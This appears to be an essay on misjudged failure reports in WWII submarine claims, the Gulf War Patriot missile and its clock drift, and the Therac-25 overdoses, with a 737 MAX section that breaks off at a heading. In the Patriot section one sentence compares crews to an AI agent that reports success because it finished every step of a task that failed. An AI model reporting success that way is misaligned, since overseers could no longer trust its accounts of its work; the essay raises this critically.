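In January 1943 the heads of the US Army and Navy agreed to set up the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee (JANAC), with four members from the navy and three from the army, to judge claims of Japanese ship losses. According to the foreword to JANAC's *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II* (1947), its sources included prisoners, captured documents, aerial photographs and, after the war, lists kept by Japanese shipowners and the naval ministry. All members had to agree on an assessment.

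According to HistoryNet, JANAC credited US submarines with sinking 1,314 ships, totaling about 5.3 million tons. These were 201 naval vessels and 1,113 merchant ships, more than half of all the merchant ships that American forces sank. Although the submariners did this much damage, they still overclaimed, and the post-war comparison with Japanese records cut their total for 1942 by almost half.

The committee's figures leave out some real successes. It counted merchant ships only if they were 500 gross tons or more, and it gave no credit for damaging a ship that survived. An article for the Naval Submarine League adds that the committee also omitted many small warships converted from merchant vessels, such as minesweepers and patrol craft. Some captains whose claimed sinkings are missing from the list had therefore sunk a ship. After allowing for these exclusions, the article still finds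 several hundred unexplained claims, which it compares with decoded Japanese radio messages.

About 350 of those messages concerned torpedo attacks that nobody had been able to confirm. In more than 200 of them (about 57%), the Japanese reported that the torpedoes had missed or the ship had avoided them. The 57% is not the error rate for all submarine claims, because the sample left out attacks that post-war records had already confirmed. The messages were incomplete and sometimes hard to translate, but the Japanese did not know anyone was reading them and had little reason to hide their losses.

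The patrol reports explain many of the mistakes. Captains inferred sinkings from an explosion heard at about the right time, a distant flash, a blip fading from the radar screen, or propellers that went silent. Some gave more detailed accounts that were also wrong. On 18 November 1943 *Crevalle* reported four hits and a large explosion at the bow of an escort carrier, but the Japanese message recorded no damage from three torpedoes. In April 1944 *Trigger* claimed to have sunk three passenger and cargo ships. One had sunk. The captain believed he had seen the other two settling or stopped in the water, but they were undamaged.

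The article rejects the idea that any captain deliberately filed a false report. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, but the claim need not contradict the official historian's account, in which captains exaggerated the size of their targets to hide that they had disabled the magnetic trigger. A captain could misstate a ship's tonnage and still sincerely believe he had sunk it. The article is more critical of senior officers, who accepted almost all the claims. Headquarters often learned of a sinking from decoded messages before the submarine reported it, yet there is little sign that commanders told crews how often their apparent hits had failed. Crews who thought a ship was sinking had less reason to attack it again.

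The submarine force that correctly reported its duds therefore also claimed many sinkings that had not happened, and its faulty torpedoes contributed to both kinds of report. The author thinks early explosions are the only logical explanation for many cases in which a ship seemed to blow up but was undamaged. A dud was easier to judge in good conditions, as when a torpedo visibly struck a motionless tanker at close range and did not explode. To report a sinking, a captain had to infer the fate of a ship that was often far away, in the dark, while its escorts hunted him. Captains also had more to gain from reporting a sinking than from complaining about their torpedoes, which put them at odds with the Bureau of Ordnance.

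A single reliability score for each crew would have misled the Navy about either the dud torpedoes or the number of ships sunk. If the Navy had dismissed the complaints about duds because the sinking totals were inflated, it would have kept its faulty torpedoes for longer. Accepting the totals because the complaints proved right would have meant counting ships as sunk that were still afloat. The Navy had to judge each type of claim by how well the crew could observe the event.

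### The Patriot's falling success rate

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The US Army tried to stop them with Patriot missiles, which it had acquired to shoot down aircraft and later adapted. Crews at the control stations could watch an engagement on their screens, and millions of people watched the explosions on television. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush visited the factory of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, and announced that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992).

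The official rate fell as people outside the Army began asking for the evidence. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service examined the Army's data for a House subcommittee. His *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992) quotes the Army's figures from December 1991. *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the House Committee on Government Operations' summary of the subcommittee's investigation, gives the figures that replaced them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, then published *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a review of the strongest cases.

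| Date | Rate | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | 41 of 42, or 98% | Scuds "intercepted", according to President Bush | The Christian Science Monitor |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | Scuds "successfully engaged", according to the Army | Hildreth |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel | Scuds hit, though not necessarily destroyed, according to the Army | House Committee on Government Operations |
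| April 1992 | 25% | Warheads destroyed, with the Army's "high confidence" | House Committee on Government Operations |
| September 1992 | About 9% | Engagements with strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, according to GAO | GAO |

These rates do not all measure the same thing. In the Army's later terminology, an "intercept" meant that a Patriot had flown to the general vicinity of a Scud and detonated, whether or not it damaged the Scud. Bush's figure may have been close to the truth by that definition, though few listeners would have understood it that way. A "successful" engagement was either a warhead kill, in which the Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or a mission kill, in which it pushed the Scud far enough off course to prevent significant damage in the defended area. Both outcomes would matter to a person under the missile's path, but an engineer deciding whether the Patriot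 could destroy warheads needed to know about the warhead kills.

### What the crews and investigators counted as a hit

The crews' first evidence of a hit was usually a signal on a screen. A Patriot explodes near its target and throws out metal fragments. The system's computer displayed "probable kill" when the missile had detonated near the target's predicted position, but it could not detect whether a fragment had struck anything. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, a Patriot had to explode within a few metres of a Scud to have a good chance of destroying the warhead, but its fuse could go off at up to six times that distance and the computer would still record a probable kill.

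A Patriot might also explode near the wrong object. Iraq's modified Scuds were badly built and often broke up as they descended, so the radar picked up a cloud of pieces. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots fired in the war went after debris or false targets. The House investigation found no fault with the crews. They reported what the computer displayed, which confirmed only that the missile had carried out its procedure. An AI agent may similarly report success because it completed every step of a task that nonetheless failed.

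Israeli investigators saw the difference between reported and actual hits on the first day Patriots operated in Israel. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the subcommittee that the batteries reported hits on Scuds that had flown on and exploded on the ground. The batteries based these reports only on the Patriots detonating when and where intended. He said Israeli officers credited the Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps partly damaging two more.

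The Army's figures also became less reliable as they passed from the batteries to the analysts. One of the Army's two main documents was a spreadsheet that an office in the United States had compiled largely from telephone calls. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony for GAO, described several cases in which operators had reported destroying more Scud warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. Crews from different units may have claimed the same target, or counted fragments as separate warheads. The spreadsheet became evidence for a success rate, although the official responsible for it said he had kept it to follow events and had never meant it to measure performance.

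The Army's other main document concerned damage on the ground, where an intact warhead should have left a crater. One engineer had worked in Saudi Arabia for five days in February and 19 in March. He arrived at each site days or weeks after the impact, when workers had often filled the crater and removed the debris. His draft report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, and it assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone had found warhead damage, even though some units had not looked for any. The errors GAO found included a photograph of a Scud's fuel tank that was identified as a warhead disabled by a Patriot.

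Missing damage is better evidence of a warhead kill if the Scud came down in a crowded district, where people would almost certainly notice the explosion of a warhead carrying 500 to 600 pounds of high explosive. An explosion in the desert or the sea might go unnoticed. Hildreth found that in about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, the predicted impact point could have been in open or thinly populated land.

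Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up in flight and landed with warheads that failed to explode or only partly burned. When a Patriot had been fired at a Scud, the Army counted these same signs as evidence of success. To judge how strongly a dud warhead indicated a successful intercept, analysts needed to know how often Scuds failed without being intercepted.

Operators' memories could not reliably fill these gaps. Hildreth cited the case of the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Radar recordings proved that officers had been wrong about whether the airliner was climbing or descending. One operator had pressed the wrong button 23 times but remembered pressing the correct one a few times. The Patriot had no built-in recorder to check its operators' memories against.

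GAO therefore looked for evidence that would be unlikely if the Patriot had missed. In about 9% of engagements it found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing a Scud slowing sharply with debris around it after the intercept. Another 16% had weaker support, such as computer data showing that a Patriot had come close, or a report of no ground damage. Together these match the 25% of engagements for which the Army claimed high confidence. By "high confidence" the Army meant only that it was more confident about these cases than about its other claims.

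The 9% is easy to misread as the Patriot's hit rate. The true rate could have been higher, because GAO concluded that the data could neither prove nor disprove most of the claims. Even strong evidence can also mislead in an individual case. The Army's scoring had hidden this uncertainty by sorting every engagement into warhead kill, mission kill or no kill. Hildreth suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown", which would have made the scoring more like the Admiralty's grades for attacks on U-boats almost fifty years earlier.

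The Army answered part of this criticism by telling the subcommittee that it had gathered the best data it could in a war, not on a test range. This was a reasonable excuse for the lack of evidence, but it didn't make a high success rate more likely. The Army also maintained that the Patriot had delivered "a miracle performance". It had paid Raytheon, the missile's maker, $520,000 to help analyse how well the missile had worked. This doesn't prove bias, but it gave Congress good reason to want a separate review.

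### Theodore Postol's video analysis

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to judge the engagements from television footage. According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), he reviewed more than 140 tapes and identified 31 visible attempts to intercept a Scud. He classed 24 as clear misses. In the other seven, the fireball covered the target, and he judged two or possibly three of these to be hits. He saw no sign that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead, and he said the tapes showed an explosion on the ground after two of the apparent hits.

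Postol compared a Patriot's fragments to shotgun pellets, which spread out with distance. The number that strike a target falls with the square of the distance, so a Patriot that misses a Scud by 30 metres is one-ninth as likely to damage it as one that misses by 10 metres, and one that misses by 100 metres is one-hundredth as likely. He estimated that the misses ranged from less than 50 metres to more than 1,800.

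Peter Zimmerman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, disputed this. A television camera recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud at full speed travelled about 35 metres between frames. By the time the Patriot's explosion appeared on the tape, the Scud could already have moved past it, so a good intercept would look like a late one. Experts GAO consulted thought the missiles' relative positions could change by as much as 70 metres in the time a camera took to record an image. They also said that nobody could determine the distance between two objects from one camera's recording alone, and that broadcasters might have spliced together footage of different engagements.

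The frame rate is a serious objection to a measured miss of 50 metres but cannot explain one of several hundred. Because the video doesn't show depth, two objects that overlap on the screen may be far apart, so an apparent hit can be a miss. If they are clearly separated on the screen at the moment of the explosion, they are at least as far apart as they look. Postol still needed the correct scale to turn that gap into metres, and he estimated it partly from assumptions about the Scud's speed and the size of the Patriot's fireball. He also needed to know that the bright object was the warhead and not a piece of the fuel tank.

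GAO agreed with the critics that the tapes could not establish how many Scuds the Patriots hit or missed, though it did not do its own technical review of them. Postol (1992) estimated in testimony to the subcommittee that his tapes covered roughly 30% of the engagements. His analysis was better suited to challenging a claim of near-perfect success than to estimating the actual success rate. If even a modest share of the large misses he reported were real, the Patriot could not have destroyed nearly every Scud it engaged.

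Zraket preferred to rely on evidence of damage on the ground. He argued that more than 30 Scuds had fallen in each of the inhabited areas of Israel and eastern Saudi Arabia, and that common sense suggested something had prevented catastrophic destruction. The Patriot could explain this, but so could dud warheads, Scuds that broke up, and impacts in empty land.

### The Patriot's timing error

On 11 February 1991, while officials were announcing these success rates, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the Patriot's aim drifted after eight hours of continuous running. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the error. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from that area, called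 the range gate. If the object was there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To use the time in a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, but its registers held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer had to cut it short. If it kept 23 digits after the binary point, it would divide each second into 2²³, or 8,388,608, parts. A tenth of that is 838,860.8, and dropping the last 0.8 makes each tenth of a second too short by:

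0.8 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

GAO's figures give the same result. After 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second, it calculated an error of 0.3433 seconds, and 0.3433 divided by 3,600,000 is also about 0.000000095. The error is tiny at each step and grows in proportion to the running time. GAO's table of range-gate shifts implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which is within the range that Davis gave for Iraq's modified missiles:

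- After 8 hours, the clock has counted 288,000 tenths of a second. The error is about 0.0275 seconds, and the range gate has shifted by 0.0275 × 2,000 = 55 metres.
- After 100 hours, the error is about 0.3433 seconds, and the shift is 0.3433 × 2,000 ≈ 687 metres.

The Israeli data showed that the range gate shifted by 20% after a battery had run for eight hours. The project office said the system would lose track of a Scud once the shift reached 50%. At 2.5 percentage points an hour, a battery would reach that limit after about 20 hours.

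The Army believed this report. Its engineers confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, five days after receiving the data. The report had better evidence behind it than the claims of destroyed Scuds because Israeli commanders had attached external data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to use the recorders, fearing that they might shut the system down unexpectedly.

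The Army misjudged how its own crews were using the Patriot. Engineers had designed the system to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours at each site. Officials assumed that few batteries ran for eight hours or more without a break, so they considered the Israeli experience unusual. But in the Gulf, crews had generally set up their batteries in permanent positions. Officials did not use the Israeli data to calculate when the system would fail, although they needed only the drift rate and the 50% limit.

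Army documents obtained by the Associated Press suggest another reason for the lack of urgency. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) quotes the programme office as saying it gave the change no significance "because no prior related tracking problems had been seen". The lack of observed problems was weak evidence that none had occurred, because American batteries had no recorders attached and a crew whose radar failed to track a Scud might not have known why.

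On 21 February the project office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and promised a software change. It did not define "very long". Officials thought more detail was unnecessary because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. A crew whose battery had been running for two or three days could read the message without realising that the battery was already past the limit.

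The missing precaution was to restart the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken a battery out of operation for at most four and a half minutes a day, or about 0.3% of its operating time. Even a small chance that some batteries were running for more than 20 hours would have justified a clear instruction to restart, because a battery beyond that limit could not track incoming missiles. The corrected software was the permanent solution, but it first had to reach the Gulf, and installing it required shutting a battery down for an hour or two.

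On 25 February, Alpha Battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours, about five times the limit. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded its battalion, watched a Scud approach on a monitor in his bunker and saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. The missile struck a US Army barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98.

GAO reports that the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. According to documents described by The Seattle Times, it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in Alpha's computer until after the attack. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to get from its point of entry to the base. The accounts of the warning are harder to reconcile. The newspaper reports that technicians sent no alert bulletins to operators, while GAO describes the message of 21 February.

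Army investigators concluded that nobody would ever know for certain exactly why the Patriot system failed, but called the software error the most likely explanation. GAO independently examined the software instructions and calculations and attributed the failure to the error without that reservation. The Army's public statement of 5 June 1991 did not mention that a brief shutdown might have prevented the failure. Nine days later, Lieutenant General Ellis Parker, the Army Staff director, wrote in an internal memo that restarting the system would have made the faulty calculation less likely.

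## Radiation overdoses from the Therac-25, 1985–1987

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died of complications. As with the Patriot, investigators eventually found errors in the software. The US Army had a measurement of the Patriot's error from Israeli recorders, but in at least three of the Therac-25 accidents the machine's display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation or none. The best early evidence of an overdose was what the patients felt and, later, their burns.

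In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators. They could not obtain AECL's records of how it developed the software, so they inferred much of that history from correspondence.

### From hardware interlocks to software

A medical accelerator produces a narrow beam of electrons. Doctors use the electrons directly on shallow tumours and convert them to X-rays to reach deeper ones. The Therac-25 could do both, using a turntable that moved different equipment into the beam. For electron treatment, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For X-ray treatment, the beam struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. In the turntable's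 third position, a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

The danger in any such machine is that the X-ray current comes on while the turntable is not in the X-ray position. In the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks blocked the beam if something was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine.

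The ion chambers that measured the dose gave low readings when a beam far above their range saturated them. The console could therefore show the worst overdoses as underdoses.

### Marietta and Hamilton, summer 1985

On 3 June 1985 a 61-year-old woman had electron treatment at the Kennestone clinic in Marietta, Georgia, after breast cancer surgery. She felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said this was impossible. Her oncologist at first attributed the redness that followed to her disease or a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her back for treatment on the same machine. About two weeks later the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching red patch on her back, as if a burn had gone through her body. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with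 a typical treatment dose of around 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

When Still asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, the company's engineers told him three days later that it could not. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that he had asked "some rather odd questions" and said it had no report of the incident until the patient's lawsuit reached it in March 1986. But she had sued on 13 November 1985, and according to an FDA memo, AECL received official notice that month. AECL did not investigate. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and the FDA apparently did not hear about the Marietta accident until after two more accidents in Texas in spring 1986.

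The second overdose happened on 26 July 1985 at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "H-tilt", "no dose" and "treatment pause". The operator pressed P to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause. The machine paused again, and the operator kept pressing P until the fifth pause, when the machine required a full reset. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day.

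The patient, a 40-year-old woman, described an "electric tingling shock" in her hip. When she came back three days later in pain and badly swollen, the clinic took the machine out of service and AECL sent an engineer. She died of her cancer that November. The autopsy report noted that if she had lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation. An AECL technician estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

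### A repair for an unproven cause

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton malfunction but suspected one of the three microswitches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers wired in the error they thought had occurred and found that a single broken connection could make the position signal ambiguous, and that a locking plunger could engage when the turntable was far out of place. They changed the design so that the computer could still identify the position if one switch failed, and added a software check on the switches. The clinics could return to normal operation in September 1985.

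Deliberately wiring a suspected fault into a machine can show that the fault could cause an accident, but not that it did. AECL admitted to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause", but told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold.

Leveson and Turner suggest the figure may have come from the failure rate of a microswitch, typically about 1 in 100,000. If an accident that once needed one switch failure now needs two independent ones, the risk from switches falls about 100,000-fold. But if there was a 10% chance that something else caused the Hamilton overdose, the repair would leave that tenth of the risk untouched, and the expected improvement would be about tenfold at most. Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause, because the machine's behaviour and the injury resembled those in a later accident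 that AECL traced to software.

The claimed improvement affected how a hospital in Yakima, Washington, judged the third overdose. AECL had modified the hospital's machine in September 1985. In December a woman developed red stripes on her right hip after treatment there, and she completed her course on the same machine in January 1986.

The staff investigated several possible causes of the stripes. They could have matched slots in the trays that shaped the beam, but someone had already thrown away the trays from her treatment. Chemotherapy should have affected other treated areas too, and would not have left stripes. The staff also X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the pattern. On 31 January 1986 they wrote to AECL.

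AECL replied on 24 February that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have produced the damage. It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital recorded "cause unknown". Its physicist later explained that the staff had not believed an accelerator malfunction was possible after an improvement of five orders of magnitude. AECL's unproven repair had therefore made the next report less credible, even to the staff making it. The patient survived with a chronic ulcer and needed skin grafts.

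### Two overdoses at Tyler, 1986

On 21 March 1986 a man arrived at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth electron treatment after having a tumour removed from his back. The operator, who was experienced and typed quickly, entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. The screen displayed "beam ready" and she turned the beam on.

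The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". A sheet attached to it explained the code only as "dose input 2". The display showed that 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested had been delivered, so she pressed P to proceed.

The patient, alone in a shielded room, felt a thump and heat, like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when a second burst came, which felt like electricity shocking his arm. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator did not know anything was wrong until the patient pounded on the door. A doctor saw intense reddening but suspected an electric shock. The centre's physicist found the machine's calibration normal, and staff used it for the rest of the day. The patient died five months later. Later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500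 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across.

The centre shut the machine down the next day. Two AECL engineers tested it for a day without producing a Malfunction 54, and one of them reportedly told the centre that the machine could not overdose a patient. The physicist, Fritz Hager, said AECL staff also told him that they knew of no other overexposures. AECL staff suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none and concluded that the machine did not appear capable of giving a patient a shock. This finding should have made an overdose seem a more likely explanation, because it eliminated the main alternative. Instead, the centre took the finding, along with another normal calibration, as evidence that the machine was safe and resumed treatment on 7 April.

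Four days later the same operator was treating a man with skin cancer on his face. She made and corrected the same slip, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning. He said he had felt "fire" on the side of his face, seen a flash and heard a sound like frying eggs. Hager immediately took the machine out of service. The patient died on 1 May.

### How fast editing caused Malfunction 54

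Malfunction 54 resulted from a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which operations running at the same time happen to finish. In simplified form, this is what happened:

1. The operator typed "x", accepted the other values and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One routine read the mode and energy, looked up the beam settings for X-rays, and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
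3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line.
4. The software checked for edits only while a certain flag was set. It should have kept this flag until all the magnets were ready, but it cleared the flag after the first delay in the sequence. It therefore missed the operator's change.
5. When the magnets were ready, the routine found that data entry was complete and moved to the next stage without reading the mode again.
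6. A separate routine had read the new mode and turned the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently had no check that compared the turntable with the beam settings.

The operator's screen showed an electron treatment, and the turntable was in the right position for one. But the machine still had its X-ray settings, so it fired a concentrated electron beam at far too high a current. The beam saturated the ion chambers, so the display showed an underdose. The patients at Tyler had received the kind of unspread electron beam that Still had asked about from Marietta and that AECL had told him was impossible.

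### Reproducing the fault

Hager worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After many attempts, they found that the fault appeared only if they edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce it at will. He first measured about 804 rads, then realised that his ion chamber was saturated. After adjusting his method, he concluded that the dose was over 4,000 rads.

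The next day an AECL engineer called to say he could not reproduce the error. Hager explained that the engineer had to work quickly, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine. Two days after the accident, AECL reported a measurement of 25,000 rads.

A slow typist could not have reproduced this fault in any number of tests, because the software could miss only edits made within eight seconds. AECL's day of tests in March, which found no fault, was therefore weak evidence unless its engineers had typed as fast as the operator. The missing information was her typing speed, which she had no reason to consider important because typing fast was part of being good at her job. AI developers would later have similar trouble reproducing faults that users reported.

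The older Therac-20 had the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, he experimented for two months and found that certain editing sequences, which inexperienced students were more likely to use, triggered the error. It had killed patients in Texas, but the Therac-20 had independent circuits that kept the beam off.

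### Yakima again, January 1987

The sixth accident had a different software cause. On 17 January 1987 a man at Yakima was due to receive 86 rads, including two small film exposures to check his position. The operator turned the turntable to the light position to align him, then gave the "set" command to return it to the treatment position. When the operator switched the beam on, the console showed no dose and the machine paused. The operator pressed P and it paused again. The patient reported burning in his chest, but the console still showed only the 7 rads from the film exposures. Over the next few days he developed a striped burn like the one from 1985.

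AECL's engineers found the machine working perfectly. While they investigated, the hospital's physicist exposed film to the beam at X-ray settings with the turntable in the light position. The result appeared to match a film the operator had accidentally left under the patient. This was strong evidence that the turntable had been in the light position during the treatment, although nobody yet knew why the machine had been able to fire with it there.

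After a week spent checking the hardware, AECL found the explanation in the software. During set-up, a routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. The software checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. Because the counter was one byte, it returned to zero after 255, and the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator had given the "set" command during one of those passes.

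If each pass takes the same time and a tester gives the command at random moments, the chance of hitting the fault is 1 in 256 per attempt, and a hundred attempts would all miss it about two-thirds of the time. Unlike at Tyler, repeating the test would eventually have exposed the fault here, but a few clean runs did not show that the machine was safe.

AECL estimated that the patient could have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April from complications related to the overdose. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the same thing had probably happened at Hamilton.

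### AECL's reasons for disbelief

The company had some grounds for doubt. Radiotherapy often reddens skin, and doctors who saw the injuries first suspected other causes. Other Therac-25s had been running since 1983, apparently without incident, and Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. Medical accelerators had an excellent safety record. But a long record of normal treatments is weak evidence against an error that occurs only after a particular action at a particular moment. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

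AECL's formal safety analysis was weaker evidence than it looked. It was a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures could combine to cause an accident, drawn up in March 1983. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained, so in their analysis the computer could fail only through faulty hardware or random disturbances. They put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion and the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying either number. Excluding programming errors was much like applying the legal presumption that a computer was working properly to the machine whose safety was in question.

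Operators could not judge the danger of a fault from the error messages. The console displayed many faults only as "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain them. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, a later version of the investigation, that AECL had expected to use these messages only during internal development. A technician testified that "dose input 2" meant the dose was either too high or too low, so the same message could be a reason to press P to continue treatment or a reason not to. One clinic had an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

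AECL also kept the hospitals unaware of one another's reports. When it wrote to four US users after Hamilton, it did not mention an injury. By the time it told Yakima that there were apparently no similar cases, it had investigated the Hamilton injury, answered Still's question and, according to the FDA memo, received official notice of the Marietta lawsuit. Each hospital therefore treated its own case as the first. With the illustrative numbers from the infusion pump example, three independent reports would raise the probability of a design fault to about 95%. The hospitals' reports were independent because the hospitals did not know about one another's cases, and only AECL could combine them.

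AECL's representative told a users' meeting in 1986 that the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy of keeping things quiet. The worry about rumours had some basis, since a clinic that had heard about burns might misread an ordinary skin reaction. But AECL could have told the clinics in Yakima and Tyler about earlier injuries after they had described their own patients' injuries, when the news could no longer influence their reports.

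### Precautions before the cause was known

The first precautions came on 1 August 1985, days after the Hamilton accident, when AECL advised the four US users to check visually that the equipment was in position and to stop treatment if "H-tilt" appeared with an incorrect dose. AECL dropped this advice after modifying the switches. That September, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a device that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November the Canadian radiation regulator also asked for such a device, and for the machine to require a full reset after a dose-rate fault, so that operators could not simply press P to continue. AECL did not install the device, and instead of requiring a full reset it reduced the permitted retries from five to three. The regulator had not yet enforced its requests when the Tyler accidents happened.

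Requiring a reset after the first pause would not have prevented the first burst, but it would have slowed the operators at Hamilton and Tyler before they fired again and given them a reason to check on the patient. Tyler could also have plugged in its video monitor. A visual check could have caught the turntable in the light position at Yakima in 1987, but at Tyler it would have shown the turntable correctly placed for electrons. The most useful precaution would have been a hardware circuit to cut off the beam after a single abnormally strong pulse, because it did not depend on knowing why the pulse was too strong. The existing system waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.

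The FDA learned about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. On 15 April 1986 AECL told users to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its switch open, so that nobody could edit with it. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective, ordered AECL to notify users again because the April notice had not described the defect or its dangers, and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL submitted its first plan in June, including the single-pulse circuit. Clinics kept using the machines while the FDA repeatedly asked for missing details, particularly a software test plan. Disabling the key blocked the error found at Tyler but not the one at Yakima. AECL's quality assurance manager later said that the planned changes would have prevented the Yakima overdose, but nobody had installed them by then.

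On 10 February 1987, 20 months after the Marietta overdose, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine. Canada did the same. Doctors could still use it if a patient's need outweighed the risk. This exception matters to any judgement of the delay, because stopping use of the machine could deprive patients of cancer treatment. Leveson and Turner call the FDA's response impressive given its lack of experience with such problems. But other steps, such as requiring a reset or telling users about the injuries, were available in 1985 and would have interrupted little treatment.

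The recommendation lasted until August 1987. The final plan contained more than 20 changes, including the single-pulse circuit and the independent turntable sensor that the consultant had recommended almost two years earlier. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain that AECL had found every software error, but was confident that the new hardware and software safety features would prevent another catastrophe. Hardware protects against software errors only if it works independently of the software. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson warned that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

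## Pilots' reports and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered airline service in May 2017, had a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided within nine days of the first crash that Boeing had to redesign MCAS, whereas AECL, the maker of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, had told hospitals for months that the machine could not have injured their patients. Critics dispute whether the FAA did enough while it waited for the redesign.

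The most detailed account of that decision is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails, letters and interviews quoted in the House report are stronger evidence than its conclusions.

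### The flight before the crash

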